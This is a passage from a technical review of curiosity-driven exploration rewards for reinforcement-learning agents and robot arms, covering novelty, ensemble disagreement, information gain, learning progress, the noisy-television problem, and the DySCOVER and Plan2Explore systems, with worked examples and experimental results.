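The neighbours come from a random sample of the buffer. The reward is about 0.1 if their average distance is 0.1, and about 1.8 if it is 5. Maximising the sum of these rewards spreads the agent's experience as widely as possible over the space of z, so no density model is necessary. The method therefore depends on which frames the network places close together. Liu and Abbeel trained the network to give similar numbers to two copies of the same frame, altered by small shifts and changes of colour, and different numbers to different frames. This training doesn't specifically encourage the network to place two frames far apart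 when they differ only in whether a small switch is on.

An agent can also see many different things without learning much from them. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compared several scores using the same type of world model on twelve simulated tasks. In one maze with obstructed doors, the nearest-neighbour score led to about twice as many successes as the paper's own score, which estimates information gain. On a puzzle with nine buttons, the two scores led to similar coverage, but the nearest-neighbour agent flipped about ten times as many buttons to reach it. Across the mazes, the agents that spread their visits most evenly were not consistently the most successful.

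### Disagreement among models

Disagreement gives the arm a way to estimate what more data would change. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five world models on the same agent's experience. Each started from different random weights and trained on its own random resample of the data. The reward is the variance of their predictions,

r = average over the models of ‖f_i(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

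where f_i(s, a) is what model i predicts for action a in state s and f̄ is the average prediction. They borrowed the idea from query by committee, a 1992 method that asks people to label the examples on which several classifiers disagree.

On the box, all five models predict 0.5 for button A, so the variance among them is zero. For B, suppose that four models predict red and one predicts green. Their average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. When the agent's best guess is the ensemble's average prediction, the expected squared error of that guess is the variance due to chance plus the variance among the models. A's error of 0.25 is entirely due to chance. B's error is entirely due to disagreement, so it equals the variance of 0.16. An arm that chooses the button with the most disagreement presses B once and then has nothing to gain from either button.

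The formula does not contain the real next state, so the agent can score an action without taking it. However, it requires several models, which Bhaskara and Wang consider substantially more computationally intensive than using a single model. *InDRiVE* (2025), a system that trains a world model for driving without task rewards, reduces this computation by using one large world model and training only small predictors on its features. The predictors do not alter those features.

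Disagreement is misleading when the models make the same mistake. If all five were trained only on pushes that move a cup to the left, they may all predict that a push to the right also moves it left, and the arm would get no reward for pushing right. Different starting weights and resampled data make this less likely but cannot rule it out, because the models share a design and nearly all of their data.

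### Expected information gain

Information gain is much older than the scores above. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's information theory to measure how much an experiment adds to existing knowledge, and applied the measure to designing experiments meant to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, discussed measures of this kind for choosing a model's training data.

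Let θ stand for whatever the agent does not know, such as the wiring of button B or the weights of a world model, and let p(θ) be its current belief. Entropy measures how uncertain that belief is:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

It is zero when the agent is certain and one bit when two possibilities are equally likely. After action a and observation s′, Bayes' rule turns p(θ) into a new belief p(θ | s′). The agent doesn't know in advance what it will observe, so it averages over the possibilities. Expected information gain, or EIG, is the expected fall in entropy:

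EIG(a) = H(θ) − Σ p(s′ | a) H(θ | s′)

with the sum running over the possible observations s′. The possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely they are, must average to the current belief, since otherwise the agent could already predict which way its mind would change. This makes it possible to write the first entropy as an average over s′ too and combine it with the second:

EIG(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) Σ p(θ | s′) log₂ [ p(θ | s′) / p(θ) ]

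The inner sum, over θ, is the KL divergence from the old belief to the new one. Information gain is therefore also the average distance that an observation will move the agent's belief. Finally, Bayes' rule says that p(θ | s′)/p(θ) equals p(s′ | a, θ)/p(s′ | a), which gives a third form:

EIG(a) = H(s′ | a) − Σ p(θ) H(s′ | a, θ)

The expected information gain about θ is the agent's uncertainty about the outcome minus the part due to chance, which would remain even if the agent knew θ.

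For button B, the current entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits. One press removes all of it, so the expected gain is 0.72 bits. The second form gives the same answer. A red lamp moves the belief by log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, and a green one by log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits, and the average with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.72. For button A, the outcome has an entropy of one bit, but it would still have one bit if the arm knew how B was wired, so the gain is zero. The full comparison, using 1/√n for the count bonus, is as follows:

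| Score | A, first press | B, first press | A, second press | B, second press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Count bonus | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Disagreement among five models | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

If the arm did not know that A's coin was fair and considered every bias equally likely, its first press of A would give an expected 0.28 bits of information about the coin. The expected information would then fall roughly as 0.72/n, where n is the number of presses, to about 0.007 bits on the hundredth press.

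MacKay thought the main weakness of this approach was its assumption that the true explanation is among those the agent considers. If button B switches colour every tenth press, the arm will be certain after one press that it knows the colour. Every further press will then have an expected gain of zero, so the arm will never discover its mistake.

### Computing information gain for neural networks

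A neural network's θ contains thousands or millions of weights, and nobody can compute the exact belief over them. In VIME, Houthooft and colleagues approximated it by giving each weight a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. After each step, the agent calculates how the new transition would change these distributions, and its reward is the KL divergence between the new and old versions. Unlike EIG, this reward measures the information gained from the actual outcome, so a press of B that turned the lamp green would give 2.32 bits rather than 0.72. Calculating the reward requires an approximate update of the network's weights for every transition.

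On simulated control tasks with rare rewards, such as getting a car out of a valley, VIME did far better than an agent that merely added random noise to its actions, which almost never reached the goal. But VIME's approximation of the uncertainty in its model's weights ignores all correlations between them. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports that a richer description of this uncertainty, with the same method for training the policy, made exploration considerably more efficient on all three tasks tried. The quality of an information score is thus limited by how well the model's uncertainty is estimated.

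*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) computes EIG almost directly from its definition. For each possible move, the agent samples several imagined outcomes, updates its belief for each one, and subtracts the average entropy of these updated beliefs from the entropy of its starting belief. This is practical because the belief is about a small hidden summary of the situation, not all the network's weights.

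Another shortcut is to be uncertain only about the last layer of the network, as Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, do. The rest of the network computes features, and the last layer combines them linearly, so ordinary Bayesian regression gives the belief exactly. For each number the model predicts, the gain in bits is

½ log₂( 1 + variance due to uncertain weights / variance due to chance )

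Computing the ratio in the formula takes one short matrix calculation per prediction. If each button had its own feature, the information gain would be half a bit for a new button and about 0.007 bits after 99 presses, falling roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of presses. In this case, information gain is nearly the same as a count bonus. Without the information terms, Nuijten and de Vries's agent failed to reach the goal in its tenth episode on three of four control problems, although random actions did reach it.

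Unlike the formula, raw disagreement ignores how much the outcome varies by chance. Suppose an arm's models typically disagree by 1 mm about where a cup will stop. By the formula, one push is worth about 3.3 bits if chance varies the stopping point by 0.1 mm, but only 0.007 bits if chance varies it by 10 mm. Disagreement alone would score the two pushes equally. Nuijten and de Vries assume the same amount of chance everywhere, so their agent also scores them equally and overrates observations in noisy places.

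Joseph and colleagues apply the same idea to ensembles. Treating five models as the only candidates turns exploration into finding out which of the five is right, a question worth at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and a single observation can use all of that up. They avoid this limit by keeping only a simplified measure of how the models' disagreements at different steps resemble each other. They also correct for double counting. If the arm plans to press B twice, a score that rates each press separately credits the plan with 1.44 bits, twice what there is to learn. Their reward for step t of a planned sequence is

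r_t = log( D_t + N − R_t )

where D_t is the disagreement at that step, N is an estimate of the noise, and R_t is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan would already resolve. They compared it with Plan2Explore, an earlier method that rewards only D_t, using the same ensemble design. In a maze of connected rooms, the new score led to about ten times as many successes. In an easier environment with few possible arrangements of objects, Plan2Explore reached full coverage sooner.

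### Which unknowns are worth resolving

Information gain as defined so far counts every bit equally, whatever it is about. Suppose the box has a third button, C, that also gives an unknown fixed colour, with red and green equally likely, and that nobody will ever use C. Pressing C has an expected gain of one bit and pressing B only 0.72, so the arm presses C first. With a thousand such buttons, it would press all of them before B.

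MacKay had already distinguished three things an agent might want information about, each with its own criterion for choosing data. In the mid-1990s, Paass and Kindermann objected that most methods of the time gave all parameters equal attention regardless of how people would use the model. In 2023, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed measuring information about future predictions instead:

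EPIG(a) = average over a* of I( s′ ; s* | a, a* )

Here a* is a situation in which people will use the model, s* is its outcome, and I is the mutual information between that outcome and the one the agent is about to observe. If people will only press B, then C scores zero and B still scores 0.72. The agent needs to know in advance which situations will matter, as it does in Kim and colleagues' definition of active learning with a validation distribution. A robot that explores before it has a task doesn't know this.

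*Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that some parameters are hard to learn because the data cannot separate them. For physical parameters such as mass and friction, it uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of an observation changes when a parameter changes slightly. With several parameters, Fisher information is a matrix F, whose diagonal entries describe single parameters and whose off-diagonal entries show how much the effects of two parameters overlap.

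For example, an arm that drags a cup at a steady speed measures a force equal to friction × mass × gravity, so a heavy cup on a slippery table can give the same reading as a light cup on a rough one. If the arm lifts the cup, it measures only mass × gravity. With both parameters on a logarithmic scale and one unit of sensor noise, dragging provides one unit of Fisher information about mass and one about friction, for a total of two. Lifting provides one unit about mass and none about friction. An arm that maximises this total therefore keeps dragging the cup and never determines its mass or its friction.

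Yu and colleagues subtract the information that the overlap makes unusable. If k stands for the parameters the robot is trying to learn and n for the rest, the adjusted information is

F_kk − F_kn F_nn⁻¹ F_nk

For the cup's mass, dragging now scores 1 − 1 = 0 and lifting scores 1 − 0 = 1. The robot also updates the set k as it goes. To do this, it looks for combinations of parameters that its data reveal clearly, then picks individual parameters that contribute strongly to those combinations without duplicating one another.

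In simulations of four robots, a model trained on data from this method had 35% lower prediction error than one trained on data that maximised total information. Its error was 22% lower than with a version that used the same set k but left out the subtraction. All three methods estimated the parameters about equally well on average, but this method did better on the parameters that affect prediction most. On a humanoid robot with 119 physical parameters, the 16 that the method selected accounted for 53% of the prediction error. Yu and colleagues also had a real arm estimate the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes, then pick the one with the most friction and balance the stack on it. The arm succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 17% without the subtraction and 8% with total information. However, each method had only six trials for each of three arrangements.

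They also prove that their method collects at least a fixed fraction of the largest possible total information, as long as the parameters do not overlap too much. That guarantee matters less than the experiments, because total information was the worst objective in the prediction tests. The method also needs an engineer to specify the physical parameters in advance, and the weights of a neural world model have no physical meaning. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network could instead learn a small set of hidden parameters and explore to estimate them.

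## Separating what can be learned from noise

An agent rewarded for prediction error needs some way to distinguish a cup it has not yet learned about from a coin toss nobody can predict.

### The noisy television

If there is a television showing static next to the table, an arm with this reward ends up watching the static instead of pushing the cup, because the cup gets easier to predict with each push. More data would remove the error on the cup, which researchers call reducible, or epistemic, but not the error on the static, which they call irreducible, or aleatoric.

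Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, ran curious agents in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. An agent rewarded only for prediction error, not for its score, outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when the error was measured on features that help identify its own actions. The researchers saw no sign of the noisy-television problem in the games, so they tried to provoke it in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the farthest one. They added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long training.

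The action-based features did not protect the agent here, for the same reason that they don't help with a button that lights a lamp at random. A change of channel reveals that the agent pressed the remote control, so the features have to record the change. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, single out this weakness to noise that the agent itself causes.

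An agent can get stuck on events that aren't truly random, because a weak model or missing information also keeps its prediction error high. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that runs fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot would need exact knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it. If the robot seeks the largest errors, it may keep running into the wall.

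### Rewarding improvement

Let e(s, a | θ) be the error that a world model with parameters θ makes on what follows action a in state s. Schmidhuber's original reward of 1991 was this raw error:

r = e(s, a | θ_t)

In a second paper of 1991, Schmidhuber objected that this reward keeps paying for inherently unpredictable events, where nobody can expect the model to improve, and proposed rewarding improvement instead. In its simplest form, which other researchers often use to represent his idea, the agent trains its model once on the new observation and compares the errors before and after:

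r = e(s, a | θ_t) − e(s, a | θ_{t+1})

This one-step improvement is flawed because it compares the errors before and after training on the same outcome. For the random button, where red counts as 1 and green as 0, the model rightly predicts 0.5. If the lamp turns red, training moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55. The error on that press falls from 0.5 to 0.45, so the arm earns 0.05 although the model has learned nothing useful. If the next press gives green, the error falls from 0.55 to 0.495 and the arm earns a reward again. When every training step closes a tenth of the gap, the reward is always a tenth of the raw error, so the arm stays at the button. A neural network doesn't close a fixed fraction of the gap, but adjusting it to the last random outcome can still produce a false reward.

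Schmidhuber's system was less prone to this problem. A separate confidence module learned to estimate how large the world model's error usually was in each situation, and the agent's reward was the amount by which that estimate fell. The estimate is based on many outcomes, so a single lucky toss hardly changes it, and it soon stops falling for the random button.

Oudeyer and colleagues average the errors directly. They also noticed a different way for an agent to earn false rewards. Suppose an arm stacks cups, with an average error of 0.5, and then switches to flipping a light switch, with an average error of 0.1. Its error has dropped by 0.4 although it has learned nothing, so it could collect rewards by alternating between hard and easy activities. They therefore compare errors only among similar situations. As *Category-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes their method, it keeps a memory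 of all the robot's experiences and divides it into regions by similarity. If t counts the visits to region n and e_n(t) is the error on visit t, the learning progress in that region is

LP_n(t) = average of e_n over the w visits up to t − τ, minus average of e_n over the w visits up to t

where τ is how many visits back the comparison reaches. The progress is positive while the error falls and negative when it rises. For static, both averages settle at the same value and the progress is close to zero. A robot that maximises it avoids static as well as things it has already mastered, and Oudeyer and colleagues tested this on a robot dog that played with toys.

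Averaging over more visits makes the signal more reliable but slower to obtain. Suppose the error in a region varies by about 0.3 from one visit to the next, while learning lowers its average by 0.001 per visit. The average errors in two neighbouring windows of w visits differ by 0.001w because of learning, and chance changes that difference by about 0.3 × √(2/w). The effect of learning is twice as large as the effect of chance only when w reaches about 90, which means 180 visits to one region. A robot with twenty such regions would need 3,600 visits to compare them all, and by then some of its measurements would be out of date.

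Kim and colleagues avoid both regions and windows by comparing an old model with a new one:

r = e(s, a | θ_old) − e(s, a | θ_new)

The old model is a copy whose weights slowly follow those of the current model. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), each update moves the copy's weights 0.05% of the way toward the current model's, so the copy trails by roughly 2,000 updates. On the random button, suppose the copy gives red a probability of 0.5 and the current model, after a run of reds, gives it 0.55. If the next press gives red, the arm earns 0.05, and if it gives green, the arm loses 0.05. Over many presses the reward averages zero, provided that the arm computes it before training on the new outcome. Engineers still have to choose how far behind the copy trails. If it trails too closely, the two models hardly differ and the signal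 is lost in the noise, but if it trails too far behind, the arm keeps earning rewards for things it learned long ago.

### Subtracting the error that will remain

Progress signals look back at how much the error has fallen. An agent can instead estimate how much of its current error is noise and subtract that. Mavor-Parker and colleagues do this with a network that has two outputs, a prediction f(s, a) and an estimate Σ(s, a) of how much the outcome varies by chance:

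r = ‖s′ − f(s, a)‖² − λ Σ(s, a)

where λ is a weight. With λ = 1, the random button has a squared error of 0.25 and an estimated variance of 0.25, so it earns nothing. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) instead gives the model a learned summary of whatever was unpredictable about an outcome, after the outcome has occurred, so that only the predictable part can produce an error. Ensemble disagreement and expected information gain also remove the reward for known randomness.

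Bhaskara and Wang started from a broader goal and arrived at a similar subtraction. They wanted to reward the agent after each training update for the total drop in the model's error over every transition the agent had visited, because an update can improve or worsen predictions of much older observations. Computing this directly would require running the model on the agent's entire history after each update.

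A simple cancellation removes most of that work. Suppose the model's error on one push of a cup is 5 when the arm makes the push, and later updates bring it down to 3, then 2, then 1. The gains are 2, 1 and 1, and their sum is 4, which is the first error minus the last. The values in between cancel, as the sections of a telescope slide into each other. The same happens for every push, so the total improvement over the whole of training is

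Σ_t [ e(s_t, a_t | θ_t) − e(s_t, a_t | θ_end) ]

where θ_end is the model at the end of training. This is exact if early and late rewards count equally. If the agent discounts later rewards, a discounted version of the sum is only an upper bound on the total. Each visit now needs just two numbers, the error at the time and the error that will remain at the end.

The agent cannot know the second number yet, so Bhaskara and Wang replace the final model with one that has trained for as long as training helps, and replace the error on this particular outcome with its average over all possible outcomes. The remaining error is zero for a cup that moves predictably, while for static it is the noise floor, the average error of the best possible prediction.

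A small network called the critic, φ, learns to estimate this remaining error while the world model trains. At each step the world model makes its prediction, and the agent records the error. The world model then trains on what actually happened, and the agent measures its error on the same observation again. This second error becomes the critic's training target. The reward is the error before training minus the critic's updated estimate:

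r = e(s_t, a_t | θ_t) − φ(s_t, a_t)

Schmidhuber's raw error is the special case in which the critic always outputs zero. One-step improvement is the case in which the error after a single update replaces the critic's output. Bhaskara and Wang expected a learned critic to do better than that single error because it averages over many visits and applies what it learns in one place to similar places. They also expected it to learn faster than the world model, since it only has to estimate how hard something is to predict.

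The system corrects some of its own mistakes. If the critic underestimates the noise in the static, the reward stays high, so the agent keeps watching and the critic gets the data it needs to raise its estimate. The opposite mistake is harder to correct, because if the critic overestimates the error that will remain for the cup, the reward is close to zero and the agent has little reason to go back and collect the data that would lower the estimate. This is a real risk early on, when the world model has had only one or two updates on the cup and its error after training is still large.

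### A world that is half noise

Bhaskara and Wang tested the critic in a grid of 30 by 30 cells. When the agent enters a cell, it sees a pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and the world model has to predict the pattern from the cell's row and column. Each of the 450 cells in the left half has a fixed pattern, and neighbouring cells have shifted copies of each other's patterns, so the model can transfer what it learns. In the right half, each pixel is randomly black or white with equal probability on every visit. The best possible prediction there is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an error of √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07.

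The agent starts on the noisy side, next to the boundary, and takes 35,000 steps up, down, left or right. It makes 30% of its moves at random and otherwise goes to the neighbouring cell with the highest recent reward. All the methods use the same world model and differ only in the reward. Bhaskara and Wang measured the final error on the 450 learnable cells and averaged it over five runs:

| Reward | Final error on learnable cells | Share of last 5,000 steps spent on them |
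|---|---|---|
| Oracle: error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 | 95% |
| Error minus the learned critic's estimate | 1.86 | 71% |
| Error minus an estimate from a table, cell by cell | 1.91 | 32% |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| Random network distillation on the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
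| Raw error | 7.11 | about 0% |

Four of the curiosity signals produced a less accurate model than random moves did. The agent rewarded for raw error had moved permanently into the noisy half by step 15,000, and its final error of 7.11 matches that of a model that guesses 0.5 for every pixel. Random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar inputs, failed in the same way when its input was the pixels, because new random pixels always look unfamiliar, but it did well when its input was the agent's position.

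The learned critic was also the fastest. Its estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true floor by step 400. With this critic, the average error on the learnable cells fell below 3 at step 13,400, compared with step 21,700 for random network distillation on position and step 34,400 for one-step improvement.

Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result of visit counts to the time the agent spent in the noisy half, but that cannot be the full explanation. The count-based agent spent more of its late steps on learnable cells than the random agent did, yet its error was more than twice as high. The table-based critic did well with only 32% of its late steps on learnable cells. Interference may explain part of the difference. The world model trained on one new observation per step, with no replay buffer, and cells in the same row shared an input, so training on coin tosses could disturb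 what the model had learned about patterns on the left. Interference would then harm an agent that often crossed between the halves more than one that stayed in one half for long stretches.

Five runs are enough to support some of these comparisons but not others. The learned critic's worst run (error 1.98) beat the best random run (2.03). One-step improvement did worse than random moves on average, but two of its five runs beat the worst random run. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that random moves were an unusually strong baseline, because the grid has no walls and the learnable half begins right next to the starting point. In a maze with the learnable rooms at the far end, a random walk would rarely reach them.

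The problem is also unusually clear-cut in this grid because each cell is either perfectly predictable or purely random, whereas a real cup slides mostly as expected with some variation. Bhaskara and Wang left out ensemble disagreement because it needs several world models, and they did not test regional learning progress or the comparison of old and new models. Their result is good evidence that a poorly chosen curiosity reward can be worse than none, but weaker evidence that a learned critic is the best remedy. They have not yet tested the critic on anything larger than this grid.

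### Larger tests

The closest larger test, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025), uses a related signal. It also trains a second network to predict the world model's error, but this network predicts the error the model would have made before its latest round of training. The reward is that prediction minus the logarithm of the current error, so halving an error gives the same reward whether the error was large or small. Hou, An and Du prove that, under assumptions that include equal noise everywhere, the reward is at least proportional to the information gained. An informative observation therefore always gets some reward, but the proof doesn't rule out a large reward for an observation that carries only a little information. A noisy television violates the equal-noise assumption, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

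Hou and colleagues first tested their method on images of handwritten digits, in which a 0 always led to the same 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Their method's reward was about the same for both and reached zero after about 150 steps. The reward from Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps to reach zero and was higher for the random images until then.

They then tested at least seven reward signals in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions to visit, and averaged the results over ten runs. With a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room, their agent visited 1,434 positions, the most of any method. It also visited the most positions, 1,340, when standing still replaced the camera image with a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did best, with 1,276 positions. Averaged over the three conditions,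 their agent visited 7.6% more positions than the next best method.

A task with a car in a valley shows what this protection can cost. Each figure is the share of the car's possible positions and speeds that the agent reached, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise that the agent can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
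| Error on action-based features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

The disagreement agent covered much more than the learning-progress agent without noise and only slightly less with it. The gap under noise was six percentage points, smaller than the 14.6-point spread between runs of the learning-progress agent. In Atari games, learning progress gave the highest score in four of six comparisons, and noise that the agent could trigger lowered its score by less than 5% in each game. Hou and colleagues measured coverage or game scores in all these experiments. They did not measure whether the agents ended up with more accurate world models, as the grid experiment did.

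How much this matters depends on how noisy the environment is. Keller and colleagues compared 24 intrinsic rewards with the same kind of world model on simulated walking, a robot kitchen and a survival game, with no added noise. The agents first explored without a task, then practised new tasks. The researchers measured how much better they did than agents that started from scratch, as a percentage of a fully trained agent's score. Agents rewarded for plain prediction error, measured on the world model's internal state, gained 17.7 points on average, compared with 19.8 for disagreement and 20.1 for random network distillation. An engineer who works in a clean simulator may therefore lose little by using the simplest reward. The choice may matter more for a robot with a camera in someone's kitchen, which is more likely to encounter a source of noise such as a television.

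### Forgetting and the limits of the model

A model's error can fall because it is relearning something it forgot. Suppose a small network learns about cups, and its error on them falls from 1 to 0.2. It then learns about spoons and forgets the cups, so its error on cups climbs back to 1. When the arm returns to the cups, the error falls by 0.8 again. An arm that alternates between the two can be rewarded for this improvement indefinitely without learning anything new. One-step improvement and the learned critic both reward the relearning without penalizing the forgetting, which happens while the arm is elsewhere. Regional learning progress offers some protection, since the first errors after the return are higher than the stored ones and count as negative progress. Replaying old examples during training reduces the forgetting itself.

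Whether something can be learned depends on the model as well as the world. Suppose the lamp's colours look random but follow a repeating sequence of twenty. A model that sees only the current press can do no better than chance, while one that remembers the last twenty presses can predict every colour. Bhaskara and Wang accept that their critic's estimate includes error that a better model could remove. They consider this an advantage because the agent spends its time on what its present model can learn, which is reasonable if the model's size is fixed. Schmidhuber had likewise wanted a system that would turn to easy parts of the world before hard ones, which requires estimating how difficult each will be.

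A model may be able to learn something but make no visible progress at first. A network may need hundreds of presses before it picks up the sequence of twenty, and until then its error stays flat, as it would for a coin toss. An agent that follows learning progress will leave before the error starts to fall. It may never go back, even after engineers give it a longer memory, because it still has the button recorded as noise. The random moves in the grid experiment, 30% of the total, would eventually bring it back, but it would also spend some of its time on real static.

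## How a score becomes behaviour

A score rates a single observation. A robot arm also needs a policy for reaching high-scoring observations, often through several movements that bring no reward by themselves. Each new observation changes the models that compute the score, so the policy has to keep adapting.

### One cycle, step by step

Zarifis and colleagues trained a simulated arm and hand under a fixed camera using DySCOVER, a system of three networks. The vision model is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each camera frame into a small grid of numbers, and its decoder redraws the frame from that grid. Zarifis and colleagues left out the side connections that many autoencoders use to carry fine detail straight from encoder to decoder. Without them, the grid has to hold everything visible, which is necessary because the other two networks receive only the grid.

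The world model predicts the next grid from the current one, the action and a running memory. It needs the memory because a single frame doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. Its error combines the difference between the predicted and real grids with the difference between the images decoded from them. Comparing two decoded images, instead of a decoded image with the camera frame, keeps the decoder's flaws out of the prediction error.

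The policy picks the movements. Each cycle has five steps:

1. **Act.** With all weights fixed, the ten simulated arms gather 4,000 transitions. At every step the policy draws an action and the world model predicts the result.
2. **Score.** The reward for each step is a weighted sum of the vision model's error on the new frame and the world model's prediction error, r = α·r_V + β·r_W, with weights that keep either term from swamping the other.
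3. **Store.** The frames and actions go into the replay buffer. The rewards go into a temporary store for the policy.
4. **Update the policy.** A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy on the new transitions, while the encoder stays fixed.
5. **Update the models.** The vision model trains on frames from the buffer. The new encoder then compresses the stored frames again, and the world model trains on the fresh grids.

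The policy trains only on new transitions because its algorithm has to estimate how much reward the current policy earns. The models can train on old frames as well. The buffer stores frames rather than the encoder's grids because each encoder update changes the grid for every frame, which would make stored grids useless. Training the world model never updates the encoder, because the encoder could then make prediction easy by discarding whatever was hard to predict.

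### Why the arm swung about

In the first version, the world-model part of the reward was the prediction error. The arm learned strong, abrupt movements because large commands cause large changes in the picture, which produce large errors even when there is little to learn from the changes.

Suppose the world model's predictions are usually off by a tenth of the size of a movement. A 20 cm swing through empty air then has an error of 2 cm, and a 1 cm nudge has an error of 0.1 cm. If the nudge unexpectedly tips a cup, its error might be 0.4 cm. An agent rewarded in proportion to raw error would get five times as much reward for the swing as for tipping the cup.

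The corrected reward compares the error e with a reference b, the error one would expect for that frame, action and memory:

r_W = max( 0, log(e + ε) − log(b + ε) )

A small extra network learns b from the transitions of earlier cycles, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The reward for the swing is now log(2/2), which is zero, and the reward for the nudge that tips the cup is log(0.4/0.1), or about 1.4. In sample recordings, the arm moved more smoothly under this reward than under raw error and still reached more varied positions than under visual curiosity alone.

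Unlike the critic in Bhaskara and Wang's grid, this reference gives a reward that can't go below zero, so chance events can keep producing reward. Suppose a cup slides nine times in ten with an error of 0.1 and topples one time in ten with an error of 5. The average error is 0.59. Each topple gives a reward of log(5/0.59), or about 2.1, and the other pushes give zero, so the average reward stays at about 0.2 per push however long the arm continues. None of the DySCOVER experiments includes a source of randomness like the noisy television, so they don't show how much this matters.

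### What the vision model gained

The table gives each vision model's error on the 3,000 test images after 10 million simulated steps. The last column converts the mean squared error into a typical error per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| What the policy maximised | Mean squared error | Typical error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 4.08 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.2 |
| Visual error only | 3.24 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 |
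| World-model error only | 3.12 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 |
| Both, with raw world-model error | 3.02 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 |
| Both, with error relative to the reference | 2.77 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 |

The full method took about 4 million steps to reach the error that visual curiosity reached after 10 million. For a physical arm making ten movements a second, that would save nearly a week of continuous operation. Across three random seeds, the error varied by about 2% for visual curiosity and 4% for the full method. The 14.5% gap between them is therefore reliable, but the 3.7% gain from world-model error alone could be due to chance. On the Franka, a different arm, the full method's advantage was 9.5%.

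Zarifis and colleagues leave planning and manipulation to future work, so nobody knows yet whether an error of 4.2 instead of 4.6 brightness levels helps an arm pick up objects. They also left out an obvious comparison with a passive learner trained on a fixed set of images. They made the test images by having a simulator put the arm directly into different poses. A training set made the same way would match the test distribution exactly, and a passive learner trained on it might well beat all five policies.

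They also placed objects in the scene and continued training for another million steps. Visual curiosity's error ended about 10.7% above the full method's, but the full method had started with a better vision model. When they reran visual curiosity from that same model, its error ended 5.2% above the full method's. About half of the advantage therefore came from the better starting model and half from the data that the arm collected among the objects.

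On a further set of frames, they measured the error separately for the robot and the objects, which occupy a small part of each picture. The full method's error was 24% lower on the robot and 17% lower on the objects, but only 5.6% lower over the whole frame. Its arm had also handled the objects more, moving one by more than 5 cm about 5.5 times per cycle, compared with 4.6 for visual curiosity. The longest displacement averaged 17.9 cm instead of 12.2 cm. In one recording, the world-model reward rose while an object was moving and the visual reward did not, which fits the idea that seeking novel images and seeking novel consequences lead an arm to different places. A million steps were not enough for either method to learn the objects well, as the error on these frames was still more than ten times the error in the empty scene.

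### Planning towards surprise

DySCOVER's arm finds out how much reward a movement earns only after making it. If it tips a cup by accident and earns a large reward, the policy update makes tipping more likely. But the world model trains on the same event in the same cycle, so there is less left to learn when the arm returns to the cup. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, call this retrospective novelty. Their agent, Plan2Explore, instead looks for novelty it has not yet reached.

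Plan2Explore uses ensemble disagreement, which an agent can compute before it acts. It measures how much five small networks disagree when they predict the features of the next frame. A larger world model, trained on everything the agent has seen, compresses frames into short lists of numbers and can predict what follows from any of them without new camera images. The agent starts from stored situations and uses this model to imagine many sequences under its current policy. The reward at each imagined step is the disagreement among the five networks. Another network estimates how much disagreement would follow after the end of the sequence.

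Every step in such a sequence is an ordinary calculation, so the training program can work out how a small change in an early action would change the disagreement several steps later, and adjust the policy. The agent acts in the real environment only after this adjustment. It then adds what it sees to its data, retrains the world model and the five predictors, and generates new imagined sequences. The policy can therefore adapt to a changed score without further action in the real environment. In their earlier work on disagreement, Pathak and colleagues had adjusted a policy by differentiating the score directly, without reinforcement learning.

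Planning several steps ahead matters for tasks like opening a jar, where gripping and twisting score nothing until the lid comes off. Sekar and colleagues tested this by comparing Plan2Explore with an agent that used the same disagreement score but planned only one step beyond its stored experience. That agent did worse, and since the score was the same, the difference must come from the planning.

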